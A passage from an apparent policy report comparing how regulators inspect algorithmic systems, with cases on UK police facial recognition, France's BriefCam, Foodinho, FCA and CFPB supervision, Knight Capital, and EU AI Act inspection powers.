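About three months later, the ICO learned that police across the UK had been using a biased algorithm for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

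The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, had tested the algorithm. In some circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says that the department had bought a replacement, and that testers had found it could run without significant differences between groups.

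The audit summary for South Wales and Gwent doesn't mention the national database, so the "high" rating may not have covered searches of it. In any case, the fault was in the algorithm, and finding it required black-box access and a large set of photographs of known people. An auditor who sat beside an officer running searches would have seen lists of similar-looking faces and could not easily have told whether the mistakes affected one group more than others.

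The ICO's later audits were less favourable. Winson reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that by August 2026 the ICO had examined five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Compliance was inconsistent, and better for live than for retrospective recognition. The ICO told forces to improve training, senior oversight and record-keeping, reduce the risk of bias, and check that their systems were accurate. Essex, one of the audited forces, had by then learned that such a check could reveal a great deal.

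### Actors in Chelmsford

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect different groups, so Essex had written an equality assessment. In May 2025, after the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the assessment, experts criticised it for relying entirely on tests of other forces' algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

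The assessment said that Essex would treat groups fairly by setting the threshold at 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that this figure came from NPL's test of NEC software, which Essex didn't use. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in another company's software. A later assessment by Essex Police (2026) also lists American test results from 2022 that the supplier had provided for Corsight's algorithm during procurement.

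A careful reader of the first assessment could therefore tell that Essex lacked good evidence about its system, but finding out how well the system worked required a test.

Essex Police commissioned two studies of its facial recognition cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that, in the first, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 paid actors walk past the cameras in Chelmsford. At the force's operating threshold of 55, the system identified only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than those from other ethnic groups. False identifications were rare. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, but six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

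Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, said that Black offenders who passed the cameras were more likely to be identified than other offenders, and that this warranted further investigation. The main concern was therefore a racial difference in how often the system found wanted people, which is easy to overlook when debate focuses on wrongful stops.

Essex Police decided to pause its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, according to its *Live Facial Recognition*. Its last deployment before the pause was on August 26, 2025, and the ICO audited the force in November. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused before the audit, after identifying the risks itself, although Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* says that it paused for the audit.

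The ICO rated Essex Police's live facial recognition "reasonable" and its retrospective facial recognition "high". In its report, the ICO made the pause public and told the force to reduce the risks before restarting. That was useful, but a field test had exposed the problem, and the methods the ICO had used in Wales wouldn't have.

Watching the cameras at work wouldn't have exposed it either, because an inspector in the police van could check every alert but couldn't count the wanted people who walked past without triggering one. Production logs don't record those misses either. Essex had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, and after the relaunch Corsight announced 57 arrests and no false matches among 353,000 faces. Those figures are good evidence that false alerts are rare, but they would look the same whether the system missed one wanted person in ten or one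 in two. The Cambridge researchers could measure the misses because they knew which actors were on the watchlist and had sent them past the cameras.

### Why one test found 89% and the other 51%

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a much better result from the second test, in which the software identified 89.3% of people on the watchlist at the same threshold.

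| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Video recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022, replayed offline | Live trial in Chelmsford in 2025 |
| Participants | 401 | 188 |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Correctly identified | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Difference between ethnic groups | Not statistically significant | Statistically significant |

If 100 people on the watchlist walked past, the system would miss about 11 of them at the first rate and 49 at the second.

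NPL's participants had joined the crowds at five police deployments and made 3,988 recorded passes in total. The laboratory ran the Corsight software on the saved video, with a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs. Testing on video of real streets is more realistic than testing on passport-style pictures, but this video came from deployments in other places, three years before the Cambridge trial.

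The threshold can't explain the gap, because both tests set it at 55. Even a large change to it made only a modest difference in NPL's data, where the identification rate fell from 93.8% at a threshold of 45 to 83.1% at 63. Conditions in the street mattered about as much, with the rate ranging from 84.2% on one day in Oxford Street to 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus.

Suppose that Chelmsford had been as difficult as the worst of those days, and that the system had also behaved as though its threshold were 63. Subtracting the second effect from the first gives a rough estimate of

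84.2 − (89.3 − 83.1) = 78.0%,

which is still 27 percentage points above the Cambridge result. The variation that NPL measured therefore accounts for less than a third of the gap.

Some of the remaining difference may come from conditions that stayed the same throughout NPL's test. Participants had their watchlist photographs taken that day, with even lighting and a good camera. They were told not to look down at a phone as they approached, and the weather was bright. Police watchlists often contain older or poorer pictures, and wanted people don't follow such instructions. Essex's cameras and their positions may also have produced worse images. The two teams may not have tested identical software, because Corsight made changes after the Cambridge study.

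None of these explanations has been established. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of ecda, the county's data-analytics partnership, record advice that Essex should bring both teams together to work out why their results differed. The police had told the committee that poor-quality watchlist images were the main cause of false alerts, and that the system now rejected such images. Rejecting them might also reduce missed identifications, but only another field trial could show by how much.

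The two studies' findings on race differ less than they appear to in the table. In NPL's test, the system identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. That difference is about three times its standard error, which would be significant if NPL had set out to compare only those two groups. But they had the highest and lowest rates of six groups, and picking out the extremes makes a chance difference look more convincing than it is. NPL found no significant variation when it compared all six groups together. It also notes that more Black participants attended on the day with the highest identification rate, which would account for some of the difference.

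### A setting that changes the verdict

NPL judged the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55. At 50, its verdict depended on the length of the watchlist. With 18,000 photographs on the list, NPL expected 0.267% of Black women who weren't on it to cause a false alert, above the national guideline of one person in 1,000 (0.1%). With 1,800 photographs, it expected 0.027%, which is within the guideline. Both figures are imprecise because NPL calculated them from tests with 180,000 photographs, which produced only 21 false alerts at that threshold.

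The police could therefore make an acceptable system unacceptable by changing the threshold and the size of the watchlist, without changing the algorithm. British police can lower the threshold without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. An inspector who has NPL's report still needs to know both settings at each deployment. A reliable export of the settings would be enough, and far cheaper than attending every deployment.

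Essex asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the two studies. He advised against setting the threshold below 50 except in exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss more dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have found slightly more people on the watchlist but produced more false alerts. Essex kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

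The force says it will keep checking for unfairness by reviewing alerts and their outcomes. That review could show whether officers treat people differently after the system flags them, but not whether the system still misses half the people on the watchlist, or whom it misses. The ethics committee recommended regular tests of the algorithm, and the ICO now wants every force to test routinely for bias.

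### BriefCam: the software had gone

In France, the press found the problem before the data-protection authority, CNIL, did. On November 14, 2023, the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the police had been using video-analysis software from the Israeli company BriefCam since 2015, and that the software could recognise faces. The software lets investigators search hours of recorded video for details such as a white van or a distinctive T-shirt. French law allows such searches in criminal investigations under a magistrate's control if the authorities have filed a declaration with CNIL, but it doesn't allow them to use such software to recognise faces.

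CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) describes an investigation that began with a questionnaire, which CNIL sent to the interior ministry on December 6, 2023. CNIL received the answers on March 18, 2024. Its officers then visited the Paris judicial police on May 15 and the criminal intelligence service of the gendarmerie, France's military police force, on May 21.

The documents were enough to prove several breaches. The national police had used BriefCam for eight years before declaring it to CNIL, and sent an assessment of its effects on privacy only in January 2024. For some other video and data-analysis programs, the Paris police still had no declaration or assessment. CNIL could establish this by comparing the ministry's answers with its own files, but only once it knew the software existed.

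According to the written answers, in February 2023 the head of the national police reminded the services using the software that any facial recognition function was forbidden.

Gendarmerie staff gave a different account during CNIL's visit. They said that BriefCam had added facial recognition in an update, without the ministry asking for it, and that the service had used it once, during the riots of summer 2023. They said the feature was closer to a search for people who look similar, since it would accept even a photograph of someone's back. A ministry briefing note that CNIL obtained after the visit appeared to contradict them and confirm that investigators had used facial recognition to look for a person in a video. The note is dated January 10, 2023, before the riots, which is presumably a mistake for 2024. CNIL concluded that the use had been illegal.

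The officers couldn't examine the function because the gendarmerie had uninstalled the software in March, two months before they arrived. The visit had been planned as an inspection of equipment, but on this point it could provide only statements and documents. CNIL might have obtained the same statements in a video call, though people may speak more freely, or produce more documents, when an inspector is in the room.

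The ministry had also ordered three government inspectorates to investigate. They reported in February, before CNIL's visits, in *Usage de logiciels d’analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024). They conducted about 30 interviews and counted at least 563 uses of BriefCam, one of which involved facial recognition. In that case, police had loaded photographs of suspected rioters, some from a criminal-records database, and the software found some of the suspects in the video. Further investigation cleared those people of involvement.

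The single case is based on what staff remembered and reported. BriefCam kept logs for only 365 days, and they didn't record which functions anyone had used. The total was also incomplete, because it included nine years of use by the national police but only two by the gendarmerie. Duthe and colleagues said they were certain of the staff's good faith and called the facial-recognition aspect of the affair a false problem. They were inspectors working for the ministry under investigation, and they had no technical evidence to test that judgment.

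A live inspection would have had the same difficulty even if the software had still been installed. The menu would have shown that facial recognition was available, as would the manual or the supplier's notes on the November 2018 version, which introduced the function and switched it on by default. But inspectors could have learned how often anyone had used it only from better logs, which someone would have had to require years earlier.

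CNIL reprimanded the ministry without fining it, and gave it two months to supply the missing documents and prevent the use of facial recognition. CNIL preferred that the ministry use a version of the software without the function. Otherwise, it suggested that an administrator disable the function and that the software send an automatic warning if anyone switched it back on. Preventing its use was still necessary because other services in the ministry had kept software with similar functions.

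CNIL also inspected eight municipalities. It found no facial recognition there, the problem that had made the news, but ordered six of them to correct other breaches (*Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État*, 2024). Some used cameras to automatically detect suspected offences or unusual gatherings in the street, which French law generally forbids.

### Foodinho: testing the app from outside

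A company can uninstall software from its own computers before an inspector arrives, but it has less control over an app on thousands of workers' phones. This helped Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, in the case of Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. The Garante has investigated Foodinho twice.

In June 2021 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million after inspecting the company. An algorithm scored riders based partly on customers' ratings and on availability at busy times, and riders with higher scores could choose their shifts first. The Garante found that Foodinho hadn't properly explained the system to riders, made sure its results were accurate, or given riders an adequate way to challenge them. Documents could have established much of this, such as a missing explanation or appeals procedure,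 but checking whether the scores were accurate would require examining the system and its data.

The second case followed the death of a young Foodinho rider in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After he died, the company sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million and banned it from using facial recognition to verify riders' identities. The Garante found, among other things, that the app had passed riders' location data to other companies, even when the riders weren't working.

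A group of outside researchers called Reversing.Works had helped to expose this by studying the traffic between a rider's phone and the internet, which showed what data the app sent, when and to whom. The method requires a phone, a rider's account and technical skill, but no visit to the company or permission from it. It is a form of live inspection because the researchers examined the same app that riders used for work. A privacy notice or a list of suppliers could have named the companies meant to receive data, but would have been a poor guide to what the app sent after a shift ended.

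Traffic from a phone can't show what happens to the data on a company's servers. To learn how Foodinho calculated scores and assigned orders, the Garante had to use its legal powers to question the company and examine its systems.

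## What can financial supervisors demand, and what has it shown them?

CNIL's officers reached the gendarmerie two months after it uninstalled BriefCam, because their investigation began with a news story. A financial supervisor usually knows a firm long before anything goes wrong, because banks, lenders and insurers need a licence to operate, and the authority that grants it supervises them for as long as they hold it.

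Regulators call this continuing oversight *supervision*. The supervisor reads the firm's regular filings, meets its managers, asks how things work and tells the firm what to fix, mostly in private. It can do this without a complaint or a suspected breach, whereas *enforcement* starts from a particular suspected breach and can end in a public fine. The same authority often does both, and supervisors pass the most serious problems they find to their enforcement colleagues.

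The lender's customer won't complain to an authority, because she thinks her case is being handled. But a supervisor can ask every consumer lender for the same figures on customers in difficulty, then look more closely at the lender whose referrals fell in autumn. In July 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a broad review of this sort. According to CMS's *FCA Review* (2026), the FCA surveyed firms of different sizes in several sectors about how they check that customers get good outcomes, including what data they use and what they test.

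### The FCA's powers

The FCA oversees how British financial firms treat their customers. It has no rules specific to AI and doesn't intend to write any, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. It relies on general rules, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers accountable. Its powers to investigate are also general. Most come from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and the FCA's Handbook places further duties on licensed firms.

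**Information (section 165).** The FCA can require a firm, by written notice, to hand over any information or documents the FCA reasonably needs for its work. It could ask the lender for a dated export of the prompt, the threshold and the permissions, with a history of changes, as well as the autumn conversations and the hardship team's queue. It could then check the agent's claimed referrals against the queue from its own offices. But the lender would extract the records itself, and the FCA would get only those it knew to ask for and the lender had kept.

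**Skilled-person reviews (section 166).** The FCA can require a report from an outside expert, often an accountancy or consulting firm, and the firm under review pays for it. The FCA says this power gives it an "independent view of a firm's activities that cause the FCA concern", according to a description quoted by the pawnbrokers' trade body NPA. That wording sets a lower bar than a suspected breach. An expert could spend weeks replaying real customers' messages through a copy of the agent, or giving the hardship team old cases with planted errors.

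Section 166 also obliges companies that supply the firm with relevant services to help the expert. For the lender, those companies could include the AI company that rents out the model, although a British regulator may have trouble enforcing the duty against a company abroad. One weakness of the arrangement is that the consultancies that write these reports may want other work from the same industry.

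**Investigations.** The FCA can appoint investigators under section 167 if it has good reason to look into a firm's business, and under section 168 if circumstances suggest particular breaches or offences. Cases usually move from supervision to enforcement at this point. The investigators can require people to attend an interview and answer questions. Here, only the manager can explain what "where it can" was supposed to mean in the agent's prompt, and say whether anyone warned that customers in difficulty would lose their referrals.

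Under section 176, a magistrate can issue a warrant to search a firm's premises if, for example, the firm has ignored a demand for documents or would probably destroy them. Investigators might recover an old version of the prompt or an engineer's messages about the threshold. But the logs of a rented AI service are often on another company's servers, so a search of the lender's office may yield little more than laptops.

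**Access without a warrant (SUP 2).** The FCA rarely needs a warrant to enter a firm's business premises, because the Handbook's supervision manual, SUP, requires the firm to admit FCA representatives during reasonable hours, with or without notice. The firm must also take reasonable steps to ensure that its suppliers under important outsourcing contracts admit them. An inspector could therefore arrive unannounced, sit with the hardship team and ask an engineer to open the settings page, giving the lender little time to restore the old threshold.

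**Mystery shopping (SUP 2).** The FCA's staff or contractors can pose as retail customers and record the conversations. Mystery shoppers usually check on human sales staff, but the method suits a chatbot well because an inspector can send the same facts in a hundred different wordings. However, the agent reads the customer's account before it replies, so the shopper needs a loan account with the lender. Setting up a convincing account may require the lender's help, which would alert it to the test, and the model may recognise an invented customer anyway. A test can show that the agent failed to refer the shopper, but the inspector would still need the settings to find out why.

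### AI Live Testing

The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, a voluntary programme in which it advises firms as they try out AI services in real market conditions. The FCA's technical partner is Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI.

Seven firms joined in October 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The second group, which started in April 2026, comprises Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows again (FCA, 2026), bringing the total to fourteen firms. The first group's projects included tools for resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI*. The second group added agents that make payments and systems that look for money laundering.

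Towers, who heads the FCA's data science unit, argues in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the risks of AI can be understood only in a specific use at a specific firm. The FCA's programme therefore covers the model, the setting and its main risks, the controls on inputs and outputs, the firm's evaluation methods, its governance and the role of people. Firms go through three phases: discovery, validation of their framework and testing of the system, including some shared evaluation.

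Before launching the programme, the FCA asked for comments and received 67 responses. Many respondents thought AI models have weaknesses that tests miss and that appear only when the system runs. They also described models from outside suppliers that change without the user noticing, and suppliers who won't disclose known biases or margins of error. Some wanted assurance to rest on "observable system behaviour under stress" instead of static documents. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports these as respondents' opinions, not the FCA's findings. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms, and the rest included consultancies and AI specialists that may hope to sell the testing.

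Respondents also asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision. A firm will be more open about a fault if the person it tells can't open an investigation. But with that separation, live testing can't show how a firm behaves under compulsion. The participants are also an unusual sample, because they volunteered, the FCA picked them, and each had a well-developed prototype that it was about to launch. The lender with a long queue and a quietly raised threshold would be unlikely to apply.

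Testing of the second group was due to finish by the end of 2026, with an evaluation report to follow in the first quarter of 2027. Until that report is published, outsiders can't tell whether observing these systems in use exposed faults that the firms' own tests had missed.

The FCA published some lessons earlier, on October 19, 2026, as examples of good and poor practice. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on live testing, ordinary supervision and talks with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA publication's main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience. Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the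 FCA's chief data officer, gave a speech the same day criticising firms for building tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or can do less than the firm claims.

An examiner could find most of these faults with documents and a few interviews. If nobody at a firm can explain what a tool is for, watching people use it won't add much. But a firm may not know that it is excluding vulnerable customers until someone compares outcomes across groups. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms. That number alone doesn't show how serious the failings were or how the FCA found them.

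### What American examiners found in credit models

More specific findings come from the United States, though they concern an older use of AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine large banks and many other lenders without suspecting wrongdoing. In January 2025, a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* on advanced technologies described what its examiners had found in lenders' credit-scoring models.

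Some of the lenders' models used more than 1,000 pieces of information about each applicant. Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than others, and that lenders had not looked hard enough for a fairer model. The examiners then used freely available software to build alternatives that appeared to narrow the gaps while predicting about as well as the lenders' models.

The examiners also reviewed the letters that lenders must send to rejected applicants, which have to give the main reasons for the decision. With a simple scorecard, the lender can see which factor lowered the applicant's score the most. With a thousand interacting variables, the lender needs a second method to estimate which ones mattered, and the examiners found that lenders had not adequately checked those methods. If the stated reason is wrong, an applicant might spend a year paying down a credit card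 when something else caused the refusal.

For this work the examiners needed the models, real applicants' data and some skill in statistics, but they didn't need to watch a loan officer. Their legal powers let them examine lenders that would never have published an audit, whereas the students who searched for New York's hiring audits could count only the employers that complied.

Supervisory powers help only if regulators exercise them. In April 2025, the CFPB's new leadership planned to cut examinations by half. In November, it proposed to stop treating unintended disparities as discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the legal basis for much of this testing.

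### Guidance that leaves out the newest systems

From 2011, bank examiners worked from SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. It told banks to have models challenged by people who hadn't built them, to monitor models in use, and to compare predictions with outcomes. SR 26-2, which replaced it in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI, but examiners still ask banks about these systems.

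Financial supervisors are entitled to question a bank about its AI systems even without a guidance letter, because their power to examine banks comes from statute. But without guidance, a bank can't know in advance what a good answer looks like, and two examiners may expect different things.

If the lender were an American bank, SR 26-2 would cover its scoring program, provided the program was a conventional statistical model, but not the agent that talks to customers. An examiner who kept strictly to the guidance might confirm that the program rates messages accurately and stop there. But the customer was harmed because the higher threshold left her with the agent, so the examiner would have to follow her message from the program to the agent.

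### Knight Capital

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing new software. The software did not use machine learning, but few failures in deployment have such a detailed public account. That account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped it once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

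In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to begin on August 1. It wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27, Knight copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks:

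4,000,000 / 212 ≈ 19,000 trades per customer order,

4,000,000 / (45 × 60) ≈ 1,500 trades per second.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't wanted to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

In one attempted fix, Knight's engineers accidentally made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the next flagged orders activated it there too.

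| What an inspector might have examined | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Design documents | A plan to remove Power Peg and reuse its flag |
| The new code | Software that handled the orders correctly |
| The old code | A counter that could no longer stop Power Peg |
| Written release procedures for the router | None, so no second person had to check |
| Files on all eight servers | One server that differed from the other seven |
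| Staff e-mail on the morning of August 1 | 97 automatic messages with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| Orders entering and leaving the router | Vastly more going out than customers had placed |

The design documents and the new code did not reveal the fault, because the code Knight had installed differed from the code it had written. A careful reader of the old code might have noticed the missing counter, but could not have learned from it that one server would still be running Power Peg on August 1.

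Testing the router from outside would have been dangerous, because the first flagged test order to reach the bad server would have started the flood of orders. It would also have been unreliable. If the router spread its work evenly, each test order would have had a one-in-eight chance of reaching that server, so an inspector would have needed 23 orders for a 95% chance of reaching it, since (7/8)^23 ≈ 0.046.

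The SEC's findings suggest that the loss might have been prevented without anyone on the spot. A documentation review would have revealed that the router's team had no written procedure for releasing code, although other teams at Knight did. The SEC concluded that a simple written requirement for a double-check could have caught the missed server. Knight's description of its own controls was also incomplete and in places wrong.

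An inspector, on the other hand, would have had to visit at just the right time. The mismatch between the servers existed for a few days at most and had no effect until the new programme began. The error messages started at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and its staff didn't generally read them. An inspector would probably have ignored them too. An automatic comparison of the eight servers would have been quicker and more reliable than an inspection.

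A supervisor does better to check that a firm has such controls than to look for the fault itself. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a screen that gave no automatic warning and lagged when trading was heavy.

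Knight was already under supervision. It was registered with the SEC and belonged to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and a rule in force since 2011 required it to review these controls every year. It had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check what else could send bad orders. In October 2013, more than a year after the big loss, it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

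The same kind of mistake can easily happen with an AI service, which may run on thousands of servers. Grok's retired instructions came back through an update, much as Power Peg did. To prevent a repeat, a regulator could ask the company to show how it confirms that every server has the same prompt, filters and model version, and what shuts the service down if they differ.

### Would the same approach work for AI companies?

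A financial supervisor's influence rests largely on the licence. The FCA can restrict what a firm does or stop it from trading, so a quiet request is often enough. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models mostly operate without a comparable licence. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA could only ask chatbot companies to add clear disclaimers, and it set no deadline. Customers may not know what is regulated. In a July survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking of it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

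That boundary may move. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that, after a review of AI in retail finance, the FCA was considering whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under its oversight. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expected the FCA to review its remit within three to six months of July. Meanwhile, supervisors can oversee some AI companies as suppliers to financial firms. British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, and regulators then directly oversee its services to financial firms. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine work that suppliers do for banks. Neither route covers the same model's use outside finance, such as by a hospital or a teenager.

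Expertise is a second difference. Bank examiners have spent decades learning how loans go bad, and banks change slowly enough for that knowledge to stay useful. AI companies replace their models within months and pay salaries that no public authority can match. Advai helps the FCA, and the CFPB's examiners showed that a regulator with statisticians can produce evidence a firm hadn't looked for. But small credit models are much easier to rebuild and compare than general-purpose language models.

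Supervisors also work in secret. British law restricts what the FCA may reveal of the confidential information it receives, and American banks generally may not publish their examiners' findings. The CFPB's special edition named no lenders. Secrecy encourages firms to be frank and prevents a worrying report from starting a run on a bank. But a fault in an AI model may affect every business that rents it, and a supervisor that tells only one of them leaves the others exposed. Publishing the fault without the firm's name, as the CFPB does, would often be a reasonable compromise.

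### Capture

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The danger seems greatest with resident examiners, who spend years inside one large bank. The best-known evidence concerns the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks.

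The New York Fed responded partly by placing more specialists inside banks. One of them, Carmen Segarra, examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 after about seven months, and she said this was because she wouldn't change her finding. In 2014, ProPublica and *This American Life* published secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed anxious not to upset the bank. The New York Fed rejected her account and said it judges staff on their performance. The courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

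These accounts come from interviews and one disputed dismissal at a single institution. Broader data make supervision look more effective. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts that get less. The banks with more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and were no less profitable.

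Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied the reverse case. In 1983, a regional supervisor of savings institutions moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners didn't go with it. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks, and their failures were more expensive. Neither study compares resident examiners with visiting ones, so resident examiners who grow too friendly with a bank may still be better than no examiners but worse than visiting ones.

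Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced regulators' careers through their published CVs and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If examiners were captured by the hope of a better-paid job and went easy on banks to get hired, one would expect the opposite. The finding fits the idea that banks pay for people who understand complicated rules, but that would give regulators a different bad incentive, to keep the rules complicated.

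Supervision can also fail because supervisors are too slow to make a firm fix the problems they find, which more access wouldn't solve. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision the following month and concluded that supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

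American law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have recently examined, and the Federal Reserve moves the leaders of its examination teams to other banks after a few years. No such law covers assessors embedded at AI companies, who need the company's invitation to be there. Regular rotation would help there too, but a new assessor may need six months to learn how a company's systems fit together, and the company may have replaced those systems by then.

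## What may regulators inspect under AI and online-platform law?

Financial supervisors and data-protection authorities inspect AI under general powers, most of which predate the systems being inspected. The EU's AI Act covers AI specifically, but its inspection powers are spread across several articles and an earlier product-safety law. Officials' access depends on whether they are inspecting a system or a model, and on which company built it.

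National *market surveillance authorities*, a term from product-safety law, supervise most AI systems. Under *Article 74* of the EU AI Act, a country's financial supervisor normally fills this role for the high-risk systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. The data-protection authority or a similarly independent body fills it for biometric systems used by the police. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

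| Form of access | Legal basis | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and development data | AI Act, Article 74(12) | High-risk systems | Only the provider has to supply them |
| Source code | AI Act, Article 74(13) | High-risk systems | Only if other checks have fallen short |
| Unannounced visits, product samples | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 | Any AI system under the Act | Lawmakers had physical products in mind |
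| Inspections, access to a system, explanations | AI Act, Article 75a | Systems that the AI Office supervises | Officials can enter premises only in the EU |
| Evaluation of a model | AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models | Covers the model, not each business's use of it |

### Documents first, source code last

The provider of a high-risk system must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can get this access remotely where appropriate. It can obtain the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and has either exhausted the tests and audits that the documents and data allow or found them insufficient.

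Lawmakers tightly restricted access to source code because it is a trade secret, but a language model's source code is not especially revealing. Most of it describes how to run the calculations, while the model's behaviour depends on its weights. These two paragraphs don't mention weights, production logs or decision thresholds. An authority could argue that a system prompt counts as documentation, but if a deployer wrote the prompt, the provider may have no copy to hand over.

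*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets authorities make unannounced on-site inspections, physically check products, enter business premises and open investigations on their own initiative. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to every AI system the Act covers, high-risk or not, and to deployers, the companies that use these systems. If the lender were in the EU, an inspector could arrive without warning and ask to see the settings page.

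The inspector might then have nothing to enforce. The AI Act has few rules for systems that are not high-risk, and a customer-service agent is probably not high-risk. The lender would have to tell customers that they were talking to AI, but raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 would probably not break the Act. The financial supervisor could act on the change under consumer-protection rules.

### Can an authority question a running system?

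Rawal and colleagues argue that Article 74 lets regulators see a system's outputs on fixed data but gives them no right to new predictions on inputs they choose. On their reading, an inspector with a hiring tool's test data could see how it had scored the applicants in the file, but couldn't change one applicant's sex, run the application again and compare the scores. Rawal and colleagues have a stake in this reading because their method of explaining decisions is designed for investigators who can't make new queries.

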